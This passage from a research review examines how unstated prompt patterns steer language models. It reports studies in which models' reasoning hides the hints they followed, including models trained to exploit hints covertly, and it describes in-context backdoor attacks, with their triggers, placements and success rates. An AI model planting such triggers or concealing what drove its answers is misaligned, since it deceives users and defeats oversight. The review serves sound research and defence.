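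People outperformed the strongest model by an average of 13% at acting on the rules efficiently and by 30% at stating them. Only seven people took part, and the two scores measure different things, so the gaps are not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that a model that can state a rule about the word "lizard" won't necessarily succeed with rules that combine several features. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better than these smaller ones.

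### Whether the reasoning mentions the rule

In ordinary use, nobody asks a model which rule it followed. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) examined what GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned without being asked. Each prompt contained 7 to 15 multiple-choice examples with worked reasoning. The researchers reordered the options in these examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)", then tested the models on questions whose correct answer was not "(A)". The comparison prompt kept the options in their normal order, much like the matched prompt in the definition of influence.

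The pattern lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 18.7 percentage points and Claude 1.0's by 4.7. Nearly all of the drop came from extra answers that followed the pattern, so the drop is a fair estimate of the pattern's influence. Writing out the reasoning before answering gave some protection. With the patterned prompt, it raised Claude 1.0's accuracy from 63.2% to 80.1%, but GPT-3.5's only from 55.2% to 58.7%.

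Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias. In one example, Claude 1.0 was asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence. With the ordinary prompt, it correctly reasoned that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. With the patterned prompt, it said that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf, and chose "(A) implausible".

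Those 426 explanations also cover other biases, including one in which a user suggests an answer. That suggestion caused the study's largest loss of accuracy, 36.3 points in GPT-3.5, when the prompt contained no demonstrations. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) wrongly attributes this figure to the reordered options, which caused a loss of at most about half that size.

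The models may not have mentioned the pattern because of the format of the demonstrations. Models tend to imitate the style of their demonstrations, and none of the worked reasoning in the prompt mentioned the position of the answer. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the models also didn't mention the user's suggestion when the prompt had no demonstrations.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended this work to models trained to reason at length before answering. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, and looked at the cases where the model used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the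 omissions.

In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint in under 2% of their chains of thought. This is clearly a covert rule by the definition used here, although the models learned it from training rather than from the prompt. Anthropic notes that the questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model might have to write out the reasoning that produces its answer.

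More recent tests have found much higher report rates. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these answers, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. Among hints that changed the answer, models acknowledged 79.4% of those presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those stating that the model had chosen the same answer before.

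DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, but the difference doesn't show that models have become more open about what influences them. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in between, and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The method of judging alone can change the rate considerably. A second method, which searched for key phrases before consulting other models, put Young's overall rate at 82.6% and raised Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.3% to 98.9%.

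How often a model seems to report a hint also depends on which part of the output the researcher reads. Young's keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

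Nearly all of these hints state an answer outright, so a model can mention one by quoting it, which it can't do with an unstated rule. Young tested one cue based on position, moving the hinted wrong answer to "(A)", but included no demonstrations to establish that "(A)" was usually right. The cue changed only 186 answers across the 12 models, and Young left it out of the comparison of hint types. The 69.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often current reasoning models would report a rule they had picked up from examples.

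*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) finds that reasoning text often omits incidental influences from context. Models do sometimes disclose such influences. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) gave models a passage before asking for a decision, and examined 48 of the resulting chains of thought. All 48 openly used the passage to support a recommendation. In 25 of them, the model did so after noting a weakness in the evidence, such as that it showed only a correlation. The 48 were not a random sample, so they don't show how often models disclose such influences, but they do show that a model can disclose an influence, recognise that the evidence is weak and follow it anyway.

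### Reporting a rule or working it out again

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, combined the two tests on 11 models available in December 2025. The models first answered questions containing hints that pointed to wrong answers. Given ordinary instructions to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, though Qwen3-235B had very few trials. When then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them, the models said in 99.4% of trials that they had noticed one.

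Mehta concludes that the models had noticed the hints all along and chosen not to report them. But the question and its hint were still in the context when the follow-up arrived, so a model could have found the hint by rereading the question, even if the hint had played no part in its first answer. The 20.7% also includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so it doesn't measure how often models report the hints they use.

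The follow-up asked two questions at once, and the models may have answered them differently. Across the main experiment, models followed a hint without mentioning it 382 times. Mehta classifies 317 of these as denials in the follow-up and 65 as admissions. The reported percentages imply that models denied noticing the hint only about 33 times, so most of the 317 must be denials of something else, possibly that the hint had any influence. If so, the models usually acknowledged the hint but denied its effect on their answers.

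A leading request can also make models report things that aren't there. When Mehta told models to check for hints before answering, they reported hints in 150 of 220 questions that contained none. This figure may be too high because Mehta identified reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata" without checking the matches by hand, so a reply that there were no hints could have counted as a report of one.

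Fallshore and Schooler's students had to write down the rules from memory, but a language model that still has the demonstrations in its prompt can work out the rule from them again, as anyone reading the same prompt could. The rule it states may therefore describe the demonstrations correctly but not be what produced its answer.

Suppose a developer asks the message sorter why it marked the question about Sunday hours as urgent. The model might compare the sixteen messages, find the missing full stops and give them as the reason. It could give the same explanation if it had simply misread the message. Removing the demonstrations before asking would not recreate the human test, because the model's weights have not changed, so it would lose the rule along with the examples.

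Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a report on the model's own processing from a likely continuation of the prompt. They asked for the rule in a prompt separate from the labelling task, so GPT-4's 72% on stating rules may measure how well it finds rules in examples. Failure is easier to interpret, because if a model follows a rule but can't state it with the examples in view, neither self-knowledge nor a second look at the prompt was enough for it to state the rule.

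A model can also explain itself from general knowledge. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one process estimated the size of the sum while others worked on the digits. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. People usually explain addition this way, so the model could have learned the explanation from text without any information about its own calculation.

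### Separating the two

One test of self-knowledge is whether a model can correctly report something about itself that an outside reader of the same text could not work out. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared such reports with guesses by the same model and by other models, given only the prompt and the sentence. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the reports followed the style of the sentence rather than the temperature setting. A model asked to write something "crazy" generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real one was.

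However, a model that predicts its own behaviour better than an outside model does is not necessarily introspecting. Felix Binder and his colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour and found that they outperformed other models trained on the same behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models may differ in their training or built-in preferences, which could be enough to give a model this advantage. It therefore compared nearly identical models, and found that a model's statements about language predicted its own word probabilities no better than the other model's statements did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the overall evidence as mixed.

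The same objection applies to rules learned from a prompt. A model that tends to notice punctuation will probably follow the full-stop rule more often and be more likely to find that rule when it rereads the demonstrations. The rules it states would then match its behaviour better than an outsider's guesses would, even if it had no access to what caused its answers.

The closest existing test, by Rudolf Laine and his colleagues, gave models situations in which two rules applied equally well and asked them to predict which one they would use. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models did only slightly better than chance. A model can't easily work out the answer by rereading the text, because the text doesn't favour either rule, so the result is some evidence against self-knowledge of this kind. However, the test concerned predictions about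 future behaviour, not explanations of answers already given.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show how easily a test of introspection can be solved from the text alone. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, then asked the model to learn the groups from demonstrations. When the model succeeded, it appeared to know its own internal states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers did as well or better using only basic representations of the input words, without access to the model's activity. When they defined the groups in a way that no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

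Fine-tuning avoids part of the problem, because the training examples need not be in the prompt. Singh and colleagues describe work by Dillon Plunkett and others, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions. The models could then report those weights accurately, and the study had strong controls against their guessing the weights from the input. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it. A rule learned from a prompt is not stored in the model's parameters, so this result doesn't show that a model could report one.

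A decisive experiment would change which rule the model follows while keeping every word in the context the same. In the message sorter, researchers could use the sixteen original messages and a new one that both rules label urgent, such as "there is smoke coming from the fuse box" without a full stop. While the model answers, they would alter its internal activity, perhaps with the function vectors described earlier, to favour the full-stop rule in one set of runs and the urgency rule in the other. They would first have to confirm that the alteration switches the rule by testing it on messages that the two rules label differently.

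The model would answer "urgent" in both sets, so the text would not show which rule had produced the label. The researchers would then remove the alteration and ask the model for its reason. Traces of the altered activity would remain in the stored computations for the earlier tokens, where a genuine self-report could draw on them. If the model were only rereading the text, it should name full stops equally often in both sets. If it instead named them in 60% of the runs that used the full-stop rule and 20% of the others, the words in the context could not explain the 40-point difference.

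Even then, the alteration might only have made the model more likely to write about punctuation next. To rule this out, the researchers would need a third set of runs with an equally strong alteration where it did not affect the label. If the model mentioned full stops just as often in those runs, it would not be reporting the cause of its answer. This control matters because Singh and colleagues found that four open-weight models often reported direct interference with their internal activity when only the prompt was unusual. A model may respond to something unusual in its processing without being able to identify it or its effect.

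## Accidental patterns as a cause of errors in ordinary use

Researchers deliberately built most of the patterns described so far. In ordinary use, a pattern usually gets into a prompt because nobody checked for it. For example, a developer might pick sixteen past messages for a prompt without noticing that twelve are urgent, or an agent's failed attempts might fill its log. These patterns may change the model's answers, whether or not the model can identify them as the cause.

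### Uneven labels and the order of examples

The simplest accidental pattern is one answer appearing in the prompt more often than the others. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied this in GPT-2 and GPT-3, so their figures are dated. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then tested it on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. When one label was more common in the prompt, the model heavily favoured it. But the last label could matter more than the most common one. After three positive reviews and a final negative one, nearly 90% of the model's answers were "negative". On factual questions, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although this was correct for only 24.7% of the questions.

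Because the end of the prompt had so much influence, the order of the demonstrations mattered too. Rearranging the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. Using larger models or sixteen demonstrations did not reliably remove the problem. Yet the model could often still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. With one prompt, it would have been right 94% of the time if the threshold for answering "positive" had been a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5. The prompt had mostly made "positive" too probable, a kind of bias that a correction called calibration tries to remove.

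Label counts still affected the models of 2024. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet photographs of skin lesions and varied the share of malignant examples among the demonstrations. As that share rose, the models called new lesions malignant more often, and the relationship was nearly linear. Label counts probably matter more in this task because the images are hard to judge. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which resistance to uneven labels varied widely between models and tasks, so no single figure describes how far the effect has shrunk.

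*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how the order and position of demonstrations affect a model's ratings. Ten models rated the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, using prompts with 25 demonstrations, five for each rating. The researchers tried four orders of the demonstrations and, separately, placed them before the test review, after it, or half on each side. The table gives the percentage of 200 reviews whose rating changed at least once, for five of the models.

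| Model | Four orders | Three placements | Same prompt run twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0 | 39.4 | 6.0 |

The last column gives a rough idea of the noise, but it can't simply be subtracted from the others. Four orders give a rating more chances to change than two runs do, and Wang and colleagues measured the noise with a more random choice of words. The figures also can't be compared directly with GPT-3's swings in accuracy, because a changed rating isn't necessarily wrong. The change may correct a mistake or move a review from "positive" to "very positive". The figures do show that order still matters in recent models, at least with reasoning switched off. Placement sometimes caused real errors, as when Claude Sonnet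 4.5 lost 26 points of accuracy because the demonstrations came after the review.

*Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of how well models detect illicit promotion, found that sensitivity to the order of demonstrations fell quickly as more were added to a two-label task. But grouping them by label noticeably lowered accuracy once there were 32 or more, and the false alarm rate still depended on whether the last demonstration was illicit or harmless.

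### Features that coincide with a label

The missing full stop in the message sorter is a different kind of accident, in which a feature of the input happens to correlate with the label. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, using GPT-2 and Meta's open OPT models, all now obsolete. In prompts with four demonstrations, they added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of every demonstration with a particular label. They then added the same text to test examples with a different label, so that a model following the added text would answer wrongly.

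On one set of film reviews, the largest OPT model had an accuracy of 96.0% with an ordinary prompt. Adding the word lowered its accuracy by 20.6 points, and adding the sentence lowered it by 33.7. On another set, the word lowered the larger GPT-2 model's accuracy from 63.5% to 22.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy changed by only a few points when the added text appeared just in the demonstrations or just in the test examples, so most of the loss must have come from the link between the added text and the label.

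Tang and colleagues also tested which words the models relied on by masking each word of the prompt in turn and measuring the change in performance. The models relied heavily on the inserted word when the test examples contained it too.

They concluded that larger models are more likely to take such shortcuts, but their results only partly support this. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across their four classification datasets and across two datasets where the model had to find a film director's name or a departure date in a sentence.

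| OPT model | Classification, added word | Classification, added sentence | Finding a name or date, added word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 8.8 | 29.6 | 11.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 9.4 | 29.5 | 6.5 |
| 13 billion | 18.9 | 32.9 | 4.7 |

The largest model was clearly worse only when a single word was added to a classification task. Size made little difference with the added sentence, and larger models did better at finding names and dates.

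In prompts with eight demonstrations, adding the text to just one lowered accuracy more than adding it to four. An ideal learner would give more weight to a pattern with more examples, so this looks more like copying from the one demonstration that resembles the test example. Accuracy also fell noticeably with less artificial features, such as when the demonstrations with one label were in biblical or Shakespearean English.

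Si and colleagues' GPT-3 models, by contrast, followed sentiment rather than punctuation about 98% of the time. Those models were much larger and were given sixteen demonstrations instead of four. Tang and colleagues found that the loss shrank as they added demonstrations. A full stop is also less noticeable than a whole sentence. None of these studies repeats the added-text test on a current model. Nowak and colleagues' 2026 experiment on answer positions comes closest, but its nonsense questions had no intended rule to compete with the pattern.

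Xu and colleagues tested a coincidence that could easily arise in a hospital. They kept the number of demonstrations fixed and made malignant lesions more common among patients with one skin tone than another. The difference between the models' average predictions for the two groups reached 30 percentage points. In a similar test with chest X-rays of men and women, the largest difference was closer to 10 points. The researchers suggest that the models had more trouble identifying sex from an X-ray than skin tone from a photograph. This makes sense, since a model can't use a feature it can't detect, but two datasets are limited evidence.

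Equal rates of malignant labels in the demonstrations did not remove every difference between the skin-tone groups. GPT-4o showed little difference by skin tone without demonstrations, but with balanced demonstrations it called lesions on darker skin malignant about 10 percentage points more often than lesions on lighter skin. A developer would not have detected this by counting the labels within each group.

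### Formatting and length

The format of a prompt can also affect the answers. Zhao and colleagues rewrote their film-review task in 14 additional formats, including questions and answers, conversations and imitation web pages. Some formats worked better than others on average, but in every format accuracy still varied widely with the choice of demonstrations.

Accuracy alone can hide this fragility. When Wang and colleagues cut the instructions to a minimum in tests with Qwen3-8B, average accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. They also reversed the rating scale, so that 1 meant "very positive" and 5 meant "very negative", and changed the demonstrations to match. A model that followed the new scale would still have judged each review equally positive or negative. The share of judgments that changed was 48.8 points higher with minimal instructions than with explicit ones.

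Examples in a prompt can make up for useless instructions. *LLM in-context learning (ICL) is learning, but not how you think* (Dickson, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from Microsoft and the University of York tested GPT-4o and three other models on formal tasks, such as checking whether a string contains an even number of zeros. The researchers replaced the instructions with nonsense like "Every zumpus is a shumpus". Given enough examples, the models did nearly as well as with real instructions.

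Dickson takes this as a sign that models rely more on a prompt's statistical structure than on its meaning, although the examples were still correct and demonstrations are meant to let a model work out a task from examples. Better evidence of a problem is that demonstrations with worked reasoning, which often gave the best accuracy, also made the models most sensitive to inputs whose structure differed from the examples. A developer who tested only on inputs similar to the examples would miss this weakness.

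Models can also pick up output length from the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that when the researchers deleted the reasoning from a model's earlier turns and left only the answers, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, even though they had prompted it to reason. A system that deletes old reasoning to save space could accidentally cause the same problem. The Qwen3 thinking models, which had been through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), kept reasoning when the earlier reasoning was missing.

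### Errors that lead to more errors

On a long task, a model's own output gradually fills much of its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested what happens when that output contains mistakes. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number, and the model had to keep a running total as new words arrived. In the simplest version, each turn required one lookup and one addition. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

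Part of the decline came simply from a longer context. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers inserted errors into the record of previous answers. They counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record, but made more errors when the record contained errors.

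Prompting the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem, but the Qwen3 thinking models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning made these models less likely to continue whatever the context contains, or that removing the old reasoning helped.

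This is the clearest sign that newer training methods can remove this kind of effect, but it comes from one family of models on a simple sum. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before answering, and in *Contextual Drag* it still did much worse at an arithmetic puzzle after seeing a wrong draft.

The same researchers looked for similar failures in published records of agents. They estimate that mistakes leading to more mistakes contributed to roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks described in text). These figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers read other people's notes on each failure and judged which ones fitted.

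An early mistake can also ruin a task without making later mistakes more likely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that leave out a filter or choose the wrong column of a table, then build on the result as if it were correct. The final answer is then wrong even if every later step is sound.

In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) tries to measure the harm done by leaving a failed attempt in the context. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the success rate within three tries would have been 98.6% if the attempts had been independent, but it was 81.2%. Yang explains the shortfall with a model in which each step is about seven times as likely to fail after a failed attempt. Differences in difficulty between problems could also explain it. If the agent could not solve 19% of the problems at all, its success rate could not exceed 81%, even with failed attempts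 removed from the context.

### Agents that repeat themselves

Agents often repeat an action that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this in six small models with at most 1.7 billion parameters each. The test compared four possible tool calls, one correct and three wrong. Before any attempt, one of the wrong calls had an average probability of 0.06. Once the context contained that call and its error message, its probability rose to 0.54.

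Most of the increase came from the text of the call. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained. Within each family, the larger model was less affected. A trend line through the six models puts the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan rightly warns against using the trend line as a prediction.

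In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found an apparently opposite effect. They took 300 histories of Qwen3-8B working as an agent and copied each one, removing the most recent completed tool call and its result from the copy. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the full history and 48.8% with the shortened copy.

The two results are compatible because the calls were different. Gumaan constructed failing calls that the models were unlikely to make, so a model became much more likely to make one after seeing it in the context. Chen and colleagues used calls that the model had chosen itself, and it would often choose them again if nothing showed that it had already made them. An agent can therefore repeat a call because it imitates the record of its earlier calls or because that record is missing. Gumaan also found that deleting a failed attempt before retrying made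 exact repeats 2.6 times as common, since the model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake.

Forgetting doesn't explain all the repetition in larger models. Chen and colleagues define a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when its full history was available, and in 57.3% when the system summarised older history to save space. With summarising, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context in about a quarter of all runs.

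Loops remain a problem in recent commercial models. Under the same kind of summarising, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that did not. Hard tasks may cause both loops and failures, so loops may not explain the whole difference. The same doubt applies to *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), in which trials with more repeated action sequences tended to be less successful. In that study, the agent looped less when its perceptions had added noise.

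Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that agents treat their earlier replies as demonstrations. They tested three small models on eight games and simulated tasks. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 when it kept its full history and 68.9 when the system periodically deleted everything except the latest exchange. GPT-4o-mini improved from 64.6 to 71.1.

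Consistent with this explanation, when writing a reply, the models paid extra attention to words at about the same position in their previous replies, as if following a template. But deleting history also shortens the context, so it is unclear from the higher scores how much of the trouble came from imitation. Deleting history also lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on the household and shopping tasks, where it presumably needed information from earlier turns.

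Some loops probably don't come from copying. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviews research in which many newer models no longer get stuck in the simple loops of older ones, but reasoning models get stuck in new ways, for example by avoiding a correct but harder action. None of these studies establishes how much of the repetition in the strongest models of late 2026 comes from imitation.

### When following the pattern is right

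A model that ignored unstated patterns would be of little use. One of Zhao and colleagues' prompts consists of two labelled reviews followed by an unlabelled one. The word "Sentiment" before each label hints at the task, but the model has to infer from the two examples that the answer should be a single word, either "Positive" or "Negative". Likewise, a user who pastes in three product descriptions and asks for a fourth expects the same tone, length and layout without having to list them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* suggests that a model's use of correct demonstrations and its repetition of its own errors come from the same tendency to produce the most likely continuation.

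Even following the label counts can be right. Suppose that a customer message would have a 40% chance of being urgent if urgent and routine messages were equally common. If the real share of urgent messages is $s$, the odds become

$$\text{odds of urgent} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{s}{1-s}$$

If three-quarters of the company's messages are urgent, the chance that this one is urgent is about 67%, and the sorter should mark it urgent. If only a fifth are urgent, the chance is 14%, and the sorter should mark it routine. A prompt with twelve urgent demonstrations out of sixteen therefore helps in the first case and causes an error in the second. Xu and colleagues advise developers to match the label rates in the prompt to the real ones, both overall and within each group of patients. That requires knowing the real rates, which may change after the prompt is written.

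The full stop may also be a reasonable guide. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate an ideal learner, going by the full stop gave the correct label 99% of the time, while going by urgency did so only 90% of the time. As long as messages keep arriving from the same chat window and the same email address, the unintended rule is more accurate. If the chat software began adding full stops automatically, the rule would start to cause errors even though the prompt had not changed.

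## Patterns planted by an attacker

An attacker could plant the full-stop rule in the message sorter, and it would work just as well. Security researchers call such a hidden response a backdoor, and the feature that sets it off, here the missing full stop, the trigger. In an in-context backdoor, the attacker plants a hidden rule in the demonstrations so that the trigger in a later input changes the output.

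### What the attacker can change and needs to know

The attacker has to get patterned demonstrations into the prompt, and the trigger has to appear in a later input. A customer of the message sorter could do both by sending ordinary messages. Researchers usually assume a more powerful attacker. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who builds the demonstrations for a service such as a spam filter, while its users can only submit queries. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes one who can edit the user's question as well as the demonstrations, perhaps because the user bought the prompt from a dishonest supplier. None of these attackers can change the model's weights or training data.

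The attacker must know the task and its possible answers, but doesn't need to know the text of later inputs, as long as they contain the trigger. The trigger may also have to be in the right place.

Researchers judge an attack by its attack success rate and by the model's accuracy on clean inputs, which don't contain the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output, usually excluding inputs for which that output would be correct. Accuracy on clean inputs should stay close to normal, or somebody will notice that something is wrong.

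An attack's success rate can overstate its influence, because a model may give the attacker's answer even without the attack. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports a success rate of 62% for a small model that sorted news by topic. The untouched model gave the attacker's answer to the same inputs 34% of the time, so the attack added only 28 percentage points.

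The attack studied by Kandpal and colleagues also requires a tampered model. They fine-tuned models of 1.3 to 6 billion parameters to respond to a trigger, then tested them as if they had been released to users who wrote their own innocent prompts. Unlike an attacker who can only plant demonstrations in the prompt, this one controls the model's weights but can't foresee the prompt. In the largest model, the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time with each of 12 unfamiliar prompts for judging film reviews. Prompts that gave better accuracy also tended to make the backdoor more effective, so a user who tuned the prompt would unknowingly help the attacker. As a side effect, the tampering lowered the same model's score for translating German into English from 28.5 to 11.8.

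### Planting a pattern with correct labels

ICLAttack, developed by Zhao, Jia and colleagues, is a form of clean-label poisoning, which means that every demonstration keeps its correct label. In one version, they added a short neutral sentence to some negative film reviews in the prompt. They then added the same sentence to positive reviews and counted how many the model classified as negative.

The other version left the reviews alone and changed the words that introduced the label. The new wording appeared in some negative demonstrations and in the query. This version needs no trigger in the user's text, but it is less selective, because every query gets the attacker's wording while that prompt is in use. An attacker with that much control over the final prompt could probably change the answers more simply.

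Each prompt held about 10 or 12 demonstrations, and the researchers poisoned four to six of them. The tasks were judging film reviews, detecting offensive language and sorting news by topic. The table gives percentages for film reviews.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Clean accuracy, added sentence | Attack success, added sentence | Clean accuracy, changed wording | Attack success, changed wording |
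|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 88.9 | 88.0 | 98.7 | 87.5 | 94.6 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 90.9 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 92.0 | 93.5 | 93.2 | 90.2 | 100 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 92.9 | 93.4 | 98.2 | 94.3 | 81.9 |
| Falcon, 180 billion | 93.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 95.1 | 80.8 |

These models are old, but the effect on them was large. With clean demonstrations, three of the smaller OPT models gave the attacker's answer only 1.0% to 2.6% of the time when the sentence was added to test reviews. This comparison is slightly weaker than one with a matched prompt, in which the sentence would appear equally often with both labels.

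The sentence worked reliably only at the end of the review, where its success rate averaged 94.3% over five OPT models, compared with 18.8% at the beginning and 18.0% at random positions. If the models had learned that "reviews containing this sentence are negative", its position should have mattered much less. At the end, the sentence comes just before the label, so the models could have copied what followed it earlier, as an induction head does. The changed wording in the other version also comes just before the label, so copying would explain both versions, although Zhao, Jia and colleagues did not look inside the models to check.

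In their printed examples for two of the three tasks, the poisoned demonstrations also use a different label word from clean demonstrations of the same class, such as "bad" instead of "negative". Both words are correct, but the trigger appears with just one of them, which would make copying easier.

Other triggers worked less well on the same five OPT models. The average success rate was 51.7% with a rare word in place of the sentence and 71.7% with a fixed sentence structure. Zhao, Jia and colleagues also report a 92.7% success rate against GPT-4 on a summarising task, but in that test they altered the demonstrations' outputs and added biased instructions. The result is therefore not evidence that the attack would work on GPT-4 with correctly labelled demonstrations.

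### Changing the labels

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested demonstrations with altered labels. Each prompt had 16 film reviews, and the attacker wanted the answer "positive". The researchers used three settings:

- **Mixed reviews:** they added the trigger to eight reviews chosen at random and labelled all eight positive.
- **Negative reviews only:** they added the trigger to eight of 16 negative reviews and changed those eight labels to positive.
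- **All reviews poisoned:** they added the trigger to all 16 reviews and labelled every one positive.

The table gives the attack success rate as a percentage for four types of trigger.

| Setting | Model | Odd word | Neutral sentence | Sentence structure | Literary style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reviews | GPT-3.5 | 17 | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| Mixed reviews | GPT-4 | 11 | 38 | 21 | 19 |
| Negative reviews only | GPT-3.5 | 30 | 22 | 10 | 21 |
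| Negative reviews only | GPT-4 | 89 | 97 | 32 | 35 |
| All reviews poisoned | GPT-3.5 | 55 | 34 | 14 | 29 |
| All reviews poisoned | GPT-4 | 71 | 73 | 46 | 54 |

The settings differ in how strongly the labels favour the trigger over sentiment as the rule. With mixed reviews, about half of the eight poisoned reviews were probably positive already, so their labels fitted both rules. With only negative reviews, only the trigger could explain the positive labels. When every review was poisoned, GPT-4 still judged clean reviews correctly at least 92% of the time, so it evidently had not decided that the answer was always "positive". The results behind some of these averages vary widely. GPT-4's 73%, for example, has a reported spread of 29 points either way.

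GPT-4 was much more vulnerable to a stated rule than to the weakest version of the pattern. When the researchers added a sentence to the mixed-review prompt explaining what the trigger meant, the success rate with the odd word rose from 11% to 100%. The added sentence, however, makes this attack a planted instruction rather than an unstated rule.

*DecodingTrust* concludes that poisoned demonstrations have more effect when they are close to the test input, but its printed figures show the opposite. In GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the poisoned demonstrations came first and 6% when they came last, closest to the test input. Either the columns or the conclusion must be wrong, so this experiment doesn't show where poisoned demonstrations have the most effect.

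Another experiment in the same work used correct labels and a subtler pattern in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Eight demonstrations with one answer shared a grammatical construction, such as the passive, and eight with the other answer were ordinary examples. The researchers then tested GPT-4 on sentences where the construction did not predict the answer. If GPT-4 had relied on the construction, it would have been much more accurate on one answer than on the other. For four of the six constructions, the difference was at most one percentage point. The clearest failure involved clauses after verbs such as "knew". GPT-4's accuracy on these was already poor without demonstrations, at 58%, and fell to 51% when the construction went with the answer "does not follow".

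### Poisoning the reasoning

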